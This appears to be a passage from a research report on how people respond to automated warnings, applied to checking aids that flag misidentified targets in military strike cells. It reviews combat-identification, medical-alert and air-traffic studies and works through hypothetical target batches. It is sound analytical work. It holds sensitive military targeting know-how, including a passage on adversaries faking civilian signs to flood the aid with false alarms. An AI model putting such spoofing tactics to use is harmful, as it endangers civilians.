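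The researchers distinguished misuse (relying too much on a machine) from disuse (wrongly rejecting its help). Misuse was more common than disuse however reliable the aid was. The probability of misuse was 0.27, compared with 0.13 for disuse.

Disuse can still cause more mistakes than following wrong advice if the aid is good. As a checking aid improves, it therefore matters more that people don't ignore it. Suppose that students followed 27 per cent of the aid's wrong answers and rejected 13 per cent of its right ones, however reliable it was. Over 226 slides, the 90 per cent aid would give about 23 wrong answers, of which students would follow six, and 203 right answers, of which they would reject 26. With the 60 per cent aid, they would follow 24 wrong answers and reject 18 right ones.

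*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* describes a test in which twelve soldiers had to decide quickly whether to shoot. The test varied how well they could see and how reliable their rifles' identification system was. Neither significantly affected how many enemy targets they missed, and using the system did not slow them down in practice. This is mildly encouraging for those who worry that checks cause delay, but a test with twelve people could detect only large effects.

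Later Canadian research imitated a system in which a device on the rifle sends out a laser signal and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. In *Combat Identification (15au)*, a summary of this research for Canada's defence department, Bryant (2009) explains that the system's main drawback is that it cannot identify anybody who lacks a working transponder. If no reply arrives, the target may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend with broken equipment, so the system can at most report "unknown".

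An answer of "friend" is almost conclusive because few people other than friends can send the reply, so the soldier only has to hold fire. If the answer is "unknown", the soldier has to weigh it against everything else, including how often transponders fail and how many friends are nearby. A misidentification flag is much like an "unknown" answer. Only about 13 per cent of the flagged targets in the invented batch of 1,000 were misidentified, so a strike cell would have to investigate each flag rather than simply obey it.

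Whether an "unknown" response means that a person is probably an enemy or probably a friend depends on the mix of people the soldier meets. Suppose that transponders work for 80 per cent of friends. A soldier who meets 50 friends and 50 enemies will get 60 "unknown" responses, ten of them (17 per cent) for friends. A soldier who meets 90 friends and ten enemies will get 28 such responses, 18 of them (64 per cent) for friends.

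Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested how people use such a system in simulated combat. They recorded how often each participant correctly shot enemies and wrongly shot friends, and used these rates to calculate the participant's sensitivity (the ability to tell friends from enemies) and response bias (the general readiness to shoot). The best response bias depends on how common enemies are and how bad each mistake is. If friends and enemies are equally common and shooting a friend is ten times as bad as sparing an enemy, a soldier should shoot only when the evidence is at least ten times as likely to come from an enemy as from a friend. The researchers compared each participant's bias with the best one to tell whether that person relied on the system too much or too little.

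According to Bryant, participants were poor at estimating how reliable the aid was. They used it more when they trusted it, but their trust did not closely match its accuracy. When the researchers told them its true reliability, they trusted and used it appropriately. A second experiment changed how the aid switched on and displayed its answer, which affected participants' trust but generally not their use of the aid. Researchers therefore need to observe use directly rather than infer it from a questionnaire about trust.

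A third experiment compared ways of displaying the aid's reliability. Participants were better at telling friends from enemies when a symbol faded as reliability fell. They also used the aid more appropriately when one display combined its reliability and its identification than when separate displays showed them.

A checking aid could follow this advice by showing what share of its past flags were justified. But somebody would first have to measure that share on real targets, and makers of military equipment may be reluctant to publish it. In Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*, Jamieson says that people don't want to tell the researchers how reliable their technology is because the information is sensitive.

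### A robot that disagrees at random

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) examines what people do when a machine contradicts a judgement they have already made. A strike cell is in the same position when a decision aid warns that it may have misidentified a target.

Participants played the operator of an armed drone that visited 12 places. At each place they saw eight aerial photographs, each marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilian allies and shown for 0.65 seconds. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried and how confident they were. A robot gave its opinion, and they answered again. Finally, they decided whether to fire a missile.

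The robot agreed with half of participants' first answers and disagreed with the other half, regardless of which were right. It had told them at the start that it could make mistakes, but nobody told them its advice was random or whether their answers were correct. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. The researchers also told them that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so refusing to fire was not a safe choice.

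| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students in a laboratory | 423 US adults online |
| First identification correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identification reversed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decision about firing reversed after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Identification kept after the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Final identification correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

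The robot's objections were usually wrong. Participants' first answers were right about 70 per cent of the time, so a robot that disagreed at random would be right in only about 30 per cent of its objections. That is still higher than the 13 per cent of flags that are right in the invented batch. If a strike cell dropped 60 per cent of the flagged targets in that batch without investigating, it would spare about nine of the 15 misidentified targets that the aid had flagged, but it would also drop about 59 correct ones.

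Reversing an answer on the robot's advice meant sparing the people on the ground if the participant had first answered "enemy", and firing at them if the first answer was "civilian". In both experiments, participants were more willing to reverse to spare people than to fire at them.

The main results give this difference as regression coefficients, not as separate percentages. For the decision about firing, these are 0.75 and 0.85. If they are on the usual scale for yes-or-no outcomes, the odds of a reversal were slightly more than twice as high after a first answer of "enemy". Combined with the overall rates, this suggests participants heeded the robot in about 70 to 75 per cent of cases when this meant sparing people and in just over half when it meant killing them. These are rough estimates, partly because the coefficients also cover trials in which the robot agreed.

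A checking aid never proposes a target, so the only decisions it can reverse are decisions to strike. The most disturbing result, that random advice persuaded people to kill, is therefore a warning about software that proposes targets. For checking aids, the results suggest that people will readily accept even a bad reason to hold fire.

Among participants who kept their answer after the robot disagreed, initial confidence averaged about 66 out of 100, compared with about 50 among those who reversed it. After following the car for eight hours, the strike cell in Kabul was probably much less open to persuasion than the average participant.

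The robot's appearance made little difference. In the second experiment, participants reversed their identification in 67.9 per cent of cases when a humanoid robot disagreed with them, and in 65.1 per cent when a machine disagreed through a text box. A plain written warning on a screen might therefore be about as persuasive as a more elaborate one.

No group answered a second time without first hearing the robot's opinion, so some people may have changed their minds on their own. People hardly ever changed their answer after the robot agreed with it, which suggests that such unprompted changes were rare, but its agreement may have discouraged people from reconsidering.

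Holbrook and colleagues suggest having people think for a while before they receive advice, or giving advice only on request. The first idea suits a checking aid, because the strike cell could record its own reasons and doubts before opening the flags. The second would have the same weakness as optional target vetting.

### Friend or enemy aircraft in nine countries

A much larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), suggests that deference also depends on how much people know about AI. In the survey, about 9,000 adults in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's.

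After five practice rounds with feedback, each person completed ten rounds with partly or fully hidden features and a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds, after answering, they received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion was right. They also described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training.

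Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. This figure includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with them, so it is not directly comparable with the much higher rates in the robot experiments. If half of the suggestions were wrong, half would have contradicted the participant's first answer. If people changed their minds only when contradicted, they did so in about 46 per cent of those rounds.

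The next table shows the estimated chance of switching after advice from an algorithm, by experience with AI. The combined index gives most weight to familiarity and experience and less to a short quiz.

| Measure of AI background | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
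| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn explain the curve by the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this account, complete beginners distrust AI, people who know a little defer to it too much, and experts judge it more accurately.

A lower switching rate does not by itself show better judgement, because some of the advice was right. Better evidence comes from participants who did badly in the practice rounds. Among those with little background in AI, about half of the switches that changed whether an answer was right made it right, compared with nearly 70 per cent among those with the most background. The estimates for experts rest on few people, because only 25 of 9,016 participants answered both quiz questions fully correctly.

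Describing the algorithm as extensively tested raised the switching rate by less than two percentage points, and it made little difference to people with below-average trust in AI. Issuing a checking aid with a certificate of testing may mainly persuade staff who already trust such software.

Most participants had good reason to take advice, since they averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds and guessing would have given 2.5. Those who got all five right switched their answers in 18 per cent of rounds after advice from an algorithm, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. Horowitz and Kahn argue that there is no reason to expect military personnel to do this task differently from the public. That is doubtful, because people who identify aircraft for a living should do better than chance, and better performers in this study switched less often.

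### Tests with military personnel

There is less evidence from military personnel, and it is less consistent. *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Wilson, Long and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with 22 US Army drone operators in the Army's own flight simulator. During an hour-long mission over an area busy with civilians, software alerted the operators to armoured personnel carriers, and they had to confirm or reject each alert. The software was 90 per cent accurate for half of the operators and 70 per cent accurate for the others.

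The two groups did not differ on two standard questionnaires about trust, but operators with the accurate software agreed more strongly that they would believe it over themselves when uncertain. The difference in trust was largest among the most tired operators, who trusted the accurate software more and the inaccurate software less than their colleagues did. All 22 operators took part in the evening, mostly after more than 12 hours on duty, which is realistic for a strike cell. But dividing them by software and by three levels of fatigue leaves fewer than four per group on average, so the result about fatigue is very tentative.

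This software also searched for targets, so an operator who believed an alert added a vehicle to the report. Its errors were alerts when no vehicle was present, so the experiment provides no evidence on how operators behave when software fails to warn them.

In the laboratory experiment by Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues mentioned earlier, mock AI labels had no significant effect on cadets' decisions to shoot, whereas the robot in the other experiments changed most people's minds. This may be because the cadets could judge the scene for themselves, while participants in the robot experiments had to remember a symbol they had seen for less than a second. Military training may also have made the cadets more confident. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell whether either explanation is right.

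Another Canadian experiment, which Bryant summarises, examined how expectations affect identification. Twenty-eight reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whether each soldier they met was a friend, a neutral or an enemy. When they had read a warning of a general threat before a round, they reported more enemies. They also mistook slightly more friends and neutrals for enemies, though the evidence for this increase is weak. No machine advised them, but the result suggests that a flag of likely misidentification would have to overcome a similar expectation of enemies in a cell that has received dozens of reports of an imminent attack.

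Newer studies involve more complex missions. In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) examine people controlling collaborative combat aircraft, drones designed to fly alongside crewed jets.

### Acting on a warning and relaxing without one

People can act when an aid warns them and relax when it does not. Researchers often call the first response compliance and the second reliance, although Bryant uses "reliance" for both. *Understanding Technology Acceptance* (Mayer, Rogers and Fisk, 2009) includes compliance and reliance among the ways to measure how people use automation.

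Users' willingness to act on an aid's warnings can vary independently of their willingness to relax when it gives none. If an aid raises many false alarms but misses almost nothing, users have good reason to doubt its warnings and to relax when there are none. If it rarely warns without cause but misses many errors, they should take each warning seriously and keep checking everything else. An experiment that measures only how often people follow advice cannot show whether they make this distinction.

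The robot experiments offer some evidence on whether people relax when an aid gives no warning. When the robot agreed with participants, their confidence rose by about 16 points out of 100, although its agreement was random and roughly three in ten of their first answers were wrong. The robot stated its agreement, whereas an aid that finds nothing may display nothing, so silence could have a weaker effect. But a strike cell that knows a program has examined every target might well take the lack of a warning as agreement.

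A transponder result of "unknown" means only that no reply came. A soldier may be tempted to take it as proof of an enemy, which is the same mistake as a cell taking a missing flag as clearance. Horowitz and Kahn cite a related failure in 2003, when faults in the tracking and friend-or-foe systems of Patriot air-defence missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. They attribute the accidents partly to an error in an automated aid and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings.

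An aid that would otherwise help can do harm if the strike cell relaxes its own checks. Without an aid, the cell catches a share *c* of misidentifications. The aid flags a share *d* of them. The cell then stops a share *h* of the flagged errors and still catches a share *r* of the unflagged ones by itself. With the aid, the cell stops *dh* + (1 − *d*)*r* of all misidentifications, and the aid does harm if this is less than *c*.

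In this example, the cell catches eight of the 20 misidentified targets in the invented batch without an aid, and stops 80 per cent of the errors that an aid flags. The table compares the earlier aid, which flagged 15 of the 20, with the one that shared stale records and flagged only about six.

| Aid | Unflagged errors that the cell still catches | Misidentified targets attacked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 12 |
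| Flags 15 of 20 | 40% | 6 |
| Flags 15 of 20 | None | 8 |
| Flags 6 of 20 | 40% | About 10 |
| Flags 6 of 20 | 10% | About 14 |
| Flags 6 of 20 | None | About 15 |

The better aid reduces harm even if the cell stops checking unflagged targets, because the flags alone lead the cell to catch 12 errors, compared with eight without the aid. The weaker aid reduces harm only if the cell still catches at least 23 per cent of the errors that the aid misses. An aid that catches few errors is therefore worse than having no aid if people trust it as much as a good one.

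The calculation assumes that the cell would be equally good at catching every kind of error. But the errors that a decision aid misses may be the ones that leave no trace in any record, which the cell might have missed anyway. Relaxing would then do less harm than the table suggests. It would do great harm if the missed errors were ones that a person could have found by doing something the software cannot do, such as phoning an aid organisation.

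### From the laboratory to a strike cell

None of these experiments reproduces a strike cell. Most participants were students or members of the public, who had nothing to lose if they were wrong. They generally knew very little about the task and had no evidence to check the machine's advice against. A warning that includes a photograph of a school playground lets the strike cell judge the photograph as well as the software. People might be more likely to heed such a warning when it is correct and less likely when it is mistaken, but these experiments did not test that.

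It is unclear how real stakes would change the results. Pearson (2016) describes an earlier experiment by Lyons and Stokes in which people relied more on automation when the risk was higher, but criticises its small sample of 40 and its inconsistent human adviser. The risk was also simulated. Participants therefore lacked one reason an officer may have to override a warning, which is that the officer's own forces may die if an attack goes ahead.

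Participants in these experiments also decided alone, without a commander, lawyer or colleagues. In a strike cell, heeding a warning means contradicting the people who proposed the target, and the person who sees the warning may not be the one who decides. *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, by Merritt, Sinha and colleagues, comes a little closer to this situation. Its participants screened X-ray images with simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person, and they often failed to use either properly. However, the supposed person had no authority over them.

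The robot also gave warnings more often, objecting to half of all answers, whereas the invented checking aid flags about 11 per cent of targets, most of them false alarms. Participants judged only 12 places, so the experiments do not show whether people would tire of false alarms over several months and hundreds of targets.

A better test would give serving targeting staff realistic folders with planted errors and an aid that only warns. A second group would work without the aid. Researchers would compare how often each group caught the errors that the aid missed, which would directly measure whether the aid makes staff less vigilant. Each group would need to face about 80 such errors for the test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the share caught from 40 to 20 per cent. The aid in the invented batch missed five errors per 1,000 targets, and at that rate each group would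 have to review about 16,000 folders.

Researchers could plant errors more often, but staff who expect an error in every tenth folder will check more carefully than staff who rarely see one. A cheaper method would be to hide a few errors in the exercises that commands already run and pool the results over several years.

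## Warnings in medicine and aviation

Hospitals and air traffic control centres have used automated warnings for decades. Their records cover real decisions by professionals, which the laboratory experiments on target identification do not. Researchers have counted how often these professionals ignore a warning, and a few studies have compared warning designs.

### Choosing a threshold

Suppose a checking aid flags 80 per cent of the 20 misidentified targets in the hypothetical batch of 1,000, and 5 per cent of the 980 correctly identified ones. It raises 16 correct flags and 49 false alarms, and misses four misidentified targets. About one flag in four is correct.

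The table adds a stricter and a looser threshold for raising a flag, with a made-up estimate of how many flags the strike cell would override under each. The calculations assume that the cell is as likely to override a correct flag as a false one, and that it catches no errors without a flag.

| Threshold | Justified flags | False alarms | Share of flags justified | Share overridden | Misidentified targets attacked |
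|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 12 | 10 | 55% | 20% | About 10 |
| Medium | 16 | 49 | 25% | 50% | 12 |
| Loose | 19 | 196 | 9% | 90% | About 18 |

The loose setting misses only one error, but it leads to the most mistaken attacks because the cell dismisses nine flags in ten. If the cell investigated every flag and always reached the right answer, the order would reverse, with eight mistaken attacks under the strict setting, four under the medium one and one under the loose one. A developer therefore can't choose the best threshold without knowing how staff will respond.

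A high override rate is not by itself a sign of failure. Under the medium setting, 16 of the 65 flags mark real errors, so a cell that judged every flag perfectly would override the other 49, or 75 per cent. A cell that overrode the same share at random would stop only about four of the 16 errors. An auditor would have to know which flags each cell had overridden to tell the two apart.

### What doctors do with drug warnings

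When a doctor orders a drug on a hospital computer, software can check it against the patient's other drugs and warn of a dangerous interaction. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of such alerts. Clinicians overrode 79.8 per cent of the alerts on average, and between 55 and 96 per cent in individual studies.

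The share of overrides judged inappropriate varied far more between studies, from 3.2 per cent to over 90 per cent. Some of that spread may arise because reviewers judge the overrides after the fact and do not all use the same criteria.

People often blame high override rates on alert fatigue, in which too many alerts, or irrelevant ones, lead users to dismiss even those that matter. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined the condition in a measurable way. It describes a study in which drug-interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest rate of overrides overall. Fatigue should affect all kinds of alert about equally, so the clinicians may have underestimated the danger of drug interactions. In that case, cutting the number of alerts could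 hide real dangers, while explaining the danger better might reduce inappropriate overrides.

Ray and colleagues recommend looking for a significant and lasting fall in appropriate responses below an established baseline. A strike cell could do this only if somebody recorded its responses from the first day it used the aid.

Some evidence suggests that the number of alerts affects how carefully people respond to them. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review of alerts in hospitals, describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who received fewer than ten. The study relied on nurses' reports of their own behaviour, and a busy ward could produce both more alerts and less attention.

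The reasons doctors give for overriding alerts are not very informative. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that physicians in a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2 per cent of 7,098 interaction alerts. Their most common reasons were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33 per cent) or adjust the dose as recommended (27 per cent). If they did so, more than half of these overrides partly followed the advice, but they may have just clicked the first option on the list to close the window, in which case the alerts achieved nothing. A log of strike-cell overrides would be just as ambiguous unless it recorded what staff did about the flag, such as ordering a new image.

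Even alerts that change prescriptions may not make patients safer. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, a review that covered research up to the end of 2024, found only eight suitable studies and describes the effect on patients as unproven. Melissa Baysari, who led a study across five Australian hospitals, also sees limited evidence that alerts change practice or improve outcomes, according to Australian Pharmacist's *Are pop-ups doing more harm than good?*

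### A near-absolute block

An obvious response to overrides is to make warnings harder to dismiss. Strom and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia, published in 2010. The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which can cause dangerous bleeding in patients who take warfarin. If a clinician in the test group ordered one of these drugs for a patient on the other, the computer blocked the order. To get round the block, the clinician had to take extra steps, usually a call to the pharmacy. The control group followed the hospitals' standard practice.

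According to Penn Medicine, the university health system involved, clinicians who met the block did not reorder the drug within ten minutes in 57.2 per cent of cases, compared with 13.5 per cent in the control group. But the university's review board ended the trial after about six months because four patients in the test group had not received a drug when they needed it. None came to harm, though International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports delays of up to three days.

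The block came up 194 times, and roughly one alert in 49 led to a delay serious enough to count against the trial. The researchers blocked only one pair of drugs, which they chose because the interaction is dangerous. A hospital that blocked every flagged combination would probably delay many more treatments. The trial's measure of success also had a weakness, because the "desired response" was wrong for some patients.

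A block on strikes would do similar harm when the target was a rocket launcher about to fire, and hardly any when it was an empty barracks. In a hospital, the alert and the delay both affect the patient. But a flag on a strike protects civilians near the target, while a delay may endanger the attacker's own troops. A commander who hears about those troops every day but seldom about the civilians might remove a block that was doing more good than harm.

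### Machine learning as a filter

Hospitals can also use machine learning to remove alerts that staff have good reason to ignore. Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center (VUMC) used software to analyse which alerts users accepted and to suggest exceptions. It suggested, for example, that users are less likely to accept a reminder about breast cancer screening when the patient is in a hospice. According to VUMC's *AI aids efforts to cut nuisance alerts for health care teams* (2024), the software produced 1,727 suggestions. Of these, 76 matched changes that staff later made by hand, and interviews with clinicians supported another 20. These 96 would have removed 9.3 per cent of nearly three million alerts. The other 94 per cent of the suggestions lacked such support, so people still had to choose which ones to use.

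Machine learning can also replace rule-based alerts. At Sheba Medical Center in Israel, a machine-learning system produced nearly 100 times fewer alerts than the rule-based one, according to *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm*. The machine-learning alerts were more relevant and more likely to change a prescription.

False alarms can make clinicians override alerts out of habit and overlook correct ones, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*. A filter that learns from their responses would treat those correct alerts as false alarms too. If strike cells habitually dismissed flags about stops at aid offices, such a filter would begin to hide them. In Kabul, that was the flag with the best chance of preventing the strike. Training the filter on flags that someone outside the cell had investigated would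 be safer.

### The Nairobi trial

A trial in Kenya comes closer to a general checking aid, because the software checked for many kinds of error and warned only when it found one. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied AI Consult, a program built on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, at 15 clinics run by the company Penda Health in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. The program checked the clinician's notes during each visit and showed a green tick if it found no problem. Otherwise it showed either a yellow bell, which the clinician could open or ignore, or a red window, which the clinician had to read and acknowledge before continuing. The clinician could still leave the decision unchanged after a red warning.

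Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each clinic access to the program. Independent physicians, who did not know which group a record came from, rated a sample of the 39,849 visits. Clinicians with the program made 16 per cent fewer errors in diagnosis and 13 per cent fewer in treatment, or about one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits. In follow-up calls, 3.8 per cent of their patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the other group's patients, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. The physicians rated written records, so better note-taking may explain part of the improvement.

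In the first month, clinicians mostly did not act on the red warnings. Penda could measure this because the program also ran in "shadow mode" for the other group, logging warnings without displaying them. The clinicians who saw the warnings left only slightly fewer serious problems unresolved than those who did not. Penda's reviewers checked the red warnings and found them generally good.

Penda then appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to coach the others, discussed real cases in which a warning had helped, and showed each clinician how often they left a visit "in red" compared with their peers. The share of visits left in red fell substantially. This is relevant to checking aids because the model and the colour scheme didn't change clinicians' behaviour much until managers followed up.

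The share of visits with an initial red warning also fell during the study, from 45 to 35 per cent, among clinicians with the program. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that the clinicians had learned to avoid the errors. The clinicians may also have learned to write notes that satisfied the program. Strike cells could likewise add a routine sentence about civilian activity to every target folder, so an aid should look for the surveillance itself rather than a sentence that mentions it.

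Penda first considered running the check when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. The final version ran whenever the clinician finished a section of the notes. The equivalent for a strike cell would be to run the check before anyone briefs the commander.

Two other randomised trials tested alerts that draw attention to patients whom doctors might overlook. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) describes software that used heart traces to identify hospital patients at high risk of death. The trial covered 15,965 patients and met its primary outcome. *Automated Alerts to Improve Timely Evaluation and Treatment of Valvular Heart Disease* covers a trial at 35 American hospitals. Within 90 days, 13.4 per cent of patients whose doctors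 received alerts had a valve procedure, compared with 9.6 per cent under usual care, according to MedTech Spectrum's *Tempus AI Study Shows AI Alerts Improve Heart Valve Disease Treatment Rates*, which repeats a press release. People may find it harder to accept a warning against a strike they already want to carry out than an alert like these, which suggested a step the doctor had not yet taken.

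### The warning that Guam switched off

Hospital clinicians dismiss alerts one at a time, but on the Pacific island of Guam an organisation removed nearly all of a warning system's alerts. Early on 6 August 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 descended too soon and hit a hill about three miles short of the island's airport, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. In *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) attributed the accident mainly to the captain's poor approach and his crew's failure to check it. It also named the removal of the alerts as a contributing cause.

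The airport's minimum safe altitude warning system compared each aircraft's height with a map of the terrain and alerted a controller if the aircraft was too low. Because controllers were getting many false warnings, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, installed software that suppressed every alert within 54 nautical miles of the radar. The system reached only 55 miles, so it could still give alerts only in a ring one mile wide, less than 4 per cent of the area.

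The FAA meant the change to be temporary, but it had been in force for two and a half years when the aircraft crashed. FAA inspectors had noted it in 1995 as an "informational" item that needed no follow-up, and their April 1997 report did not mention it. After the crash, the agency could not explain to the NTSB exactly why it had made the change.

The NTSB's simulation showed that the full system would have sounded an alarm about 64 seconds before the impact. The warning would have had to pass from the controller to the airport tower and then to the crew, but the NTSB concluded that there was enough time. The FAA restored the system 17 days after the crash, with settings adjusted to reduce false alerts. Controllers then received about 18 nuisance alarms a day while work to reduce them continued. The agency could therefore have reduced the false alarms before the crash without giving up almost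 all warnings, but it had not done so.

It is less certain that the crew would have responded to a warning from the controller. Twelve seconds before the impact, a separate warning system in the cockpit announced that the aircraft had reached its minimum height. The NTSB calculated that if the crew had begun to climb then, the aircraft would probably have cleared the hill by about 450 feet. The crew did not discuss the announcement. Three seconds later the system warned that the aircraft was sinking too fast, and the first officer replied that the sink rate was okay. An earlier warning from a controller would have given them more time and come from a person, which might have helped.

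A unit that narrowed the search radius of Maven's Collateral Concern Check during a busy week might likewise never widen it again. To prevent this, every reduction could expire after a few days unless a commander renewed it in writing.

### Controllers who kept listening

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, tested whether people can tolerate frequent false alarms, which Guam might suggest they cannot. They studied 495 conflict alerts, which warn controllers that two aircraft may come too close, and used radar tracks to work out which alerts were false and how the controllers had responded. Forty-five per cent of the alerts were false, with rates ranging from 28 to 58 per cent.

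Centres with more false alerts also had more alerts without a response. But the researchers found no evidence that controllers there ignored true alerts or took longer to respond. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), a companion paper on five facilities, reports that aircraft did not lose safe separation more often where false alerts were more common.

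These results are encouraging for checking aids, but less so than they first seem. More than half of the controllers' alerts were true, compared with a quarter of the flags in the medium setting above. Controllers could also see both aircraft on their screens and judge the danger themselves. They complied less with alerts when a conflict was hard to visualise. Most misidentifications are similarly hard to see, because a wrong label in a database looks the same as a right one.

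Experiments with pilots have found the "cry wolf" effect that did not appear among the controllers. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* (2007) explains that people comply less with alerts as false alarms increase. The results may differ because the controllers had good information of their own, or because five facilities were too few to reveal a modest effect.

Surveys of air traffic alerts cannot show how often controllers wrongly ignore true alerts. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts it examined, many of which were very brief. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62 per cent of conflict alerts and 91 per cent of low-altitude warnings at centres that handle aircraft en route were nuisances. They based the estimate partly on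 whether controllers responded, so a true alert that a controller wrongly ignored could have counted as a nuisance.

Some systems are so unreliable that ignoring their warnings would be sensible. At a West African control centre, experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from an 11-month period and judged 313 false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness*. The causes included errors in combining data on the aircraft's positions. Such a centre needs better data, because changing the threshold or the wording would not make these alerts useful.

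### Designing the flag

Grading warnings by seriousness has the most evidence in its favor, though some evidence is against it. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports how often each of three levels of alert stopped a prescription at one hospital.

| Level of alert | Prescriptions flagged | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
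| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

The hospital gave the strongest alerts to the most serious problems rather than assigning levels at random, so the table does not isolate the effect of the grading. It does show that 42 per cent of the alerts were reminders that almost nobody heeded. In a study of alerts for pilots, Colcombe found that adding a middle level did not make up for the harm from a lower threshold, and the pilots still did worse at their other tasks when false alarms were more common.

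For a strike cell, this favours a top level of warning, used rarely, for findings such as an aim point inside a listed school, and a second level for conflicts that staff should resolve before the strike is approved. Minor findings could go in the target folder without interrupting anyone.

There is less direct evidence for stating the reason for a flag. AI Consult gave a reason and a suggested action with each warning, but the Nairobi trial tested only the program as a whole. *Data‐Driven Implementation Trials* describes how researchers at NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, ran randomized tests of different versions of a flu vaccination reminder and found that new wording made little difference. The hospital then removed the button that dismissed the reminder and stopped showing it in areas where staff carry out procedures. Reminders fell from 23.1 to 7.3 per patient per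 day, and staff ordered just as many vaccinations. Showing a warning only where someone can act on it may therefore matter more than its wording. A flag on a target still needs its evidence attached, because the cell cannot investigate the flag without it.

Requiring a written response to a warning is a common idea, but there is little evidence that it works. *Integrating clinical decision support systems* reports that single-site studies have shown only that requiring a justification for overriding serious alerts is feasible. The stock answers entered in drug-alert systems suggest that a menu of reasons is nearly useless. It might work better to require something more specific, such as the name of the document showing that the building is still in military use, but nobody appears to have tested this for military targets.

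The Philadelphia trial indirectly supports involving a second person, because clinicians usually had to call a pharmacist to get round the block. However, it cannot show whether they gave up their orders because of the conversation or the inconvenience. The choice of person also matters. In an earlier study of major American airline accidents involving crew errors, the NTSB found that the captain was flying and the first officer monitoring in more than 80 per cent of cases. First officers may hesitate to challenge a captain's authority, so some airlines have the first officer fly the approach while the captain monitors. A strike cell could apply the same principle by sending serious flags to someone the officer proposing the strike does not outrank.

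None of these studies tests a forced pause by itself, so the automated pause that CNA proposed has no direct support from either field. The closest evidence is discouraging, because delays ended the Philadelphia trial. In Nairobi, slow responses made the program less useful, and Penda rebuilt it to answer in under three seconds on average. A pause would be easier to justify for a planned strike on a building, where an hour's delay usually matters little, than for a strike on a moving vehicle.

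### Where the comparison weakens

False-alarm rates from medicine and aviation are probably too optimistic a guide for war, because software in those fields does not face an enemy trying to trigger its warnings. An armed group that learned what triggers a flag could put signs of civilian use on its own buildings. Suppose it did this at 98 of the 980 correct targets in the invented batch, and the medium-setting aid flagged 80 per cent of these. False alarms would rise from 49 to about 122, and the share of flags that were justified would fall from 25 per cent to about 12 per cent. Staff would then have more reason to dismiss a flag on a real school.

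A bigger difference is whether users find out if a warning was right. A controller usually sees within minutes whether two aircraft would have come too close, and a hospital can follow up with a patient. A strike cell may never learn what a flagged building was, whether or not it attacks. Strike cells therefore mostly lack the chance that controllers in the Wickens study had to learn which alerts deserved attention.

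Even with good feedback, a cell would learn slowly how reliable the aid is. If one flag in four is justified, 20 fully investigated flags could easily include as few as two justified ones or as many as nine. Two cells using the same software could therefore reach different conclusions, one that the aid was nearly worthless and the other that it was right almost half the time. Commands should pool investigation results and send each cell the combined figure.

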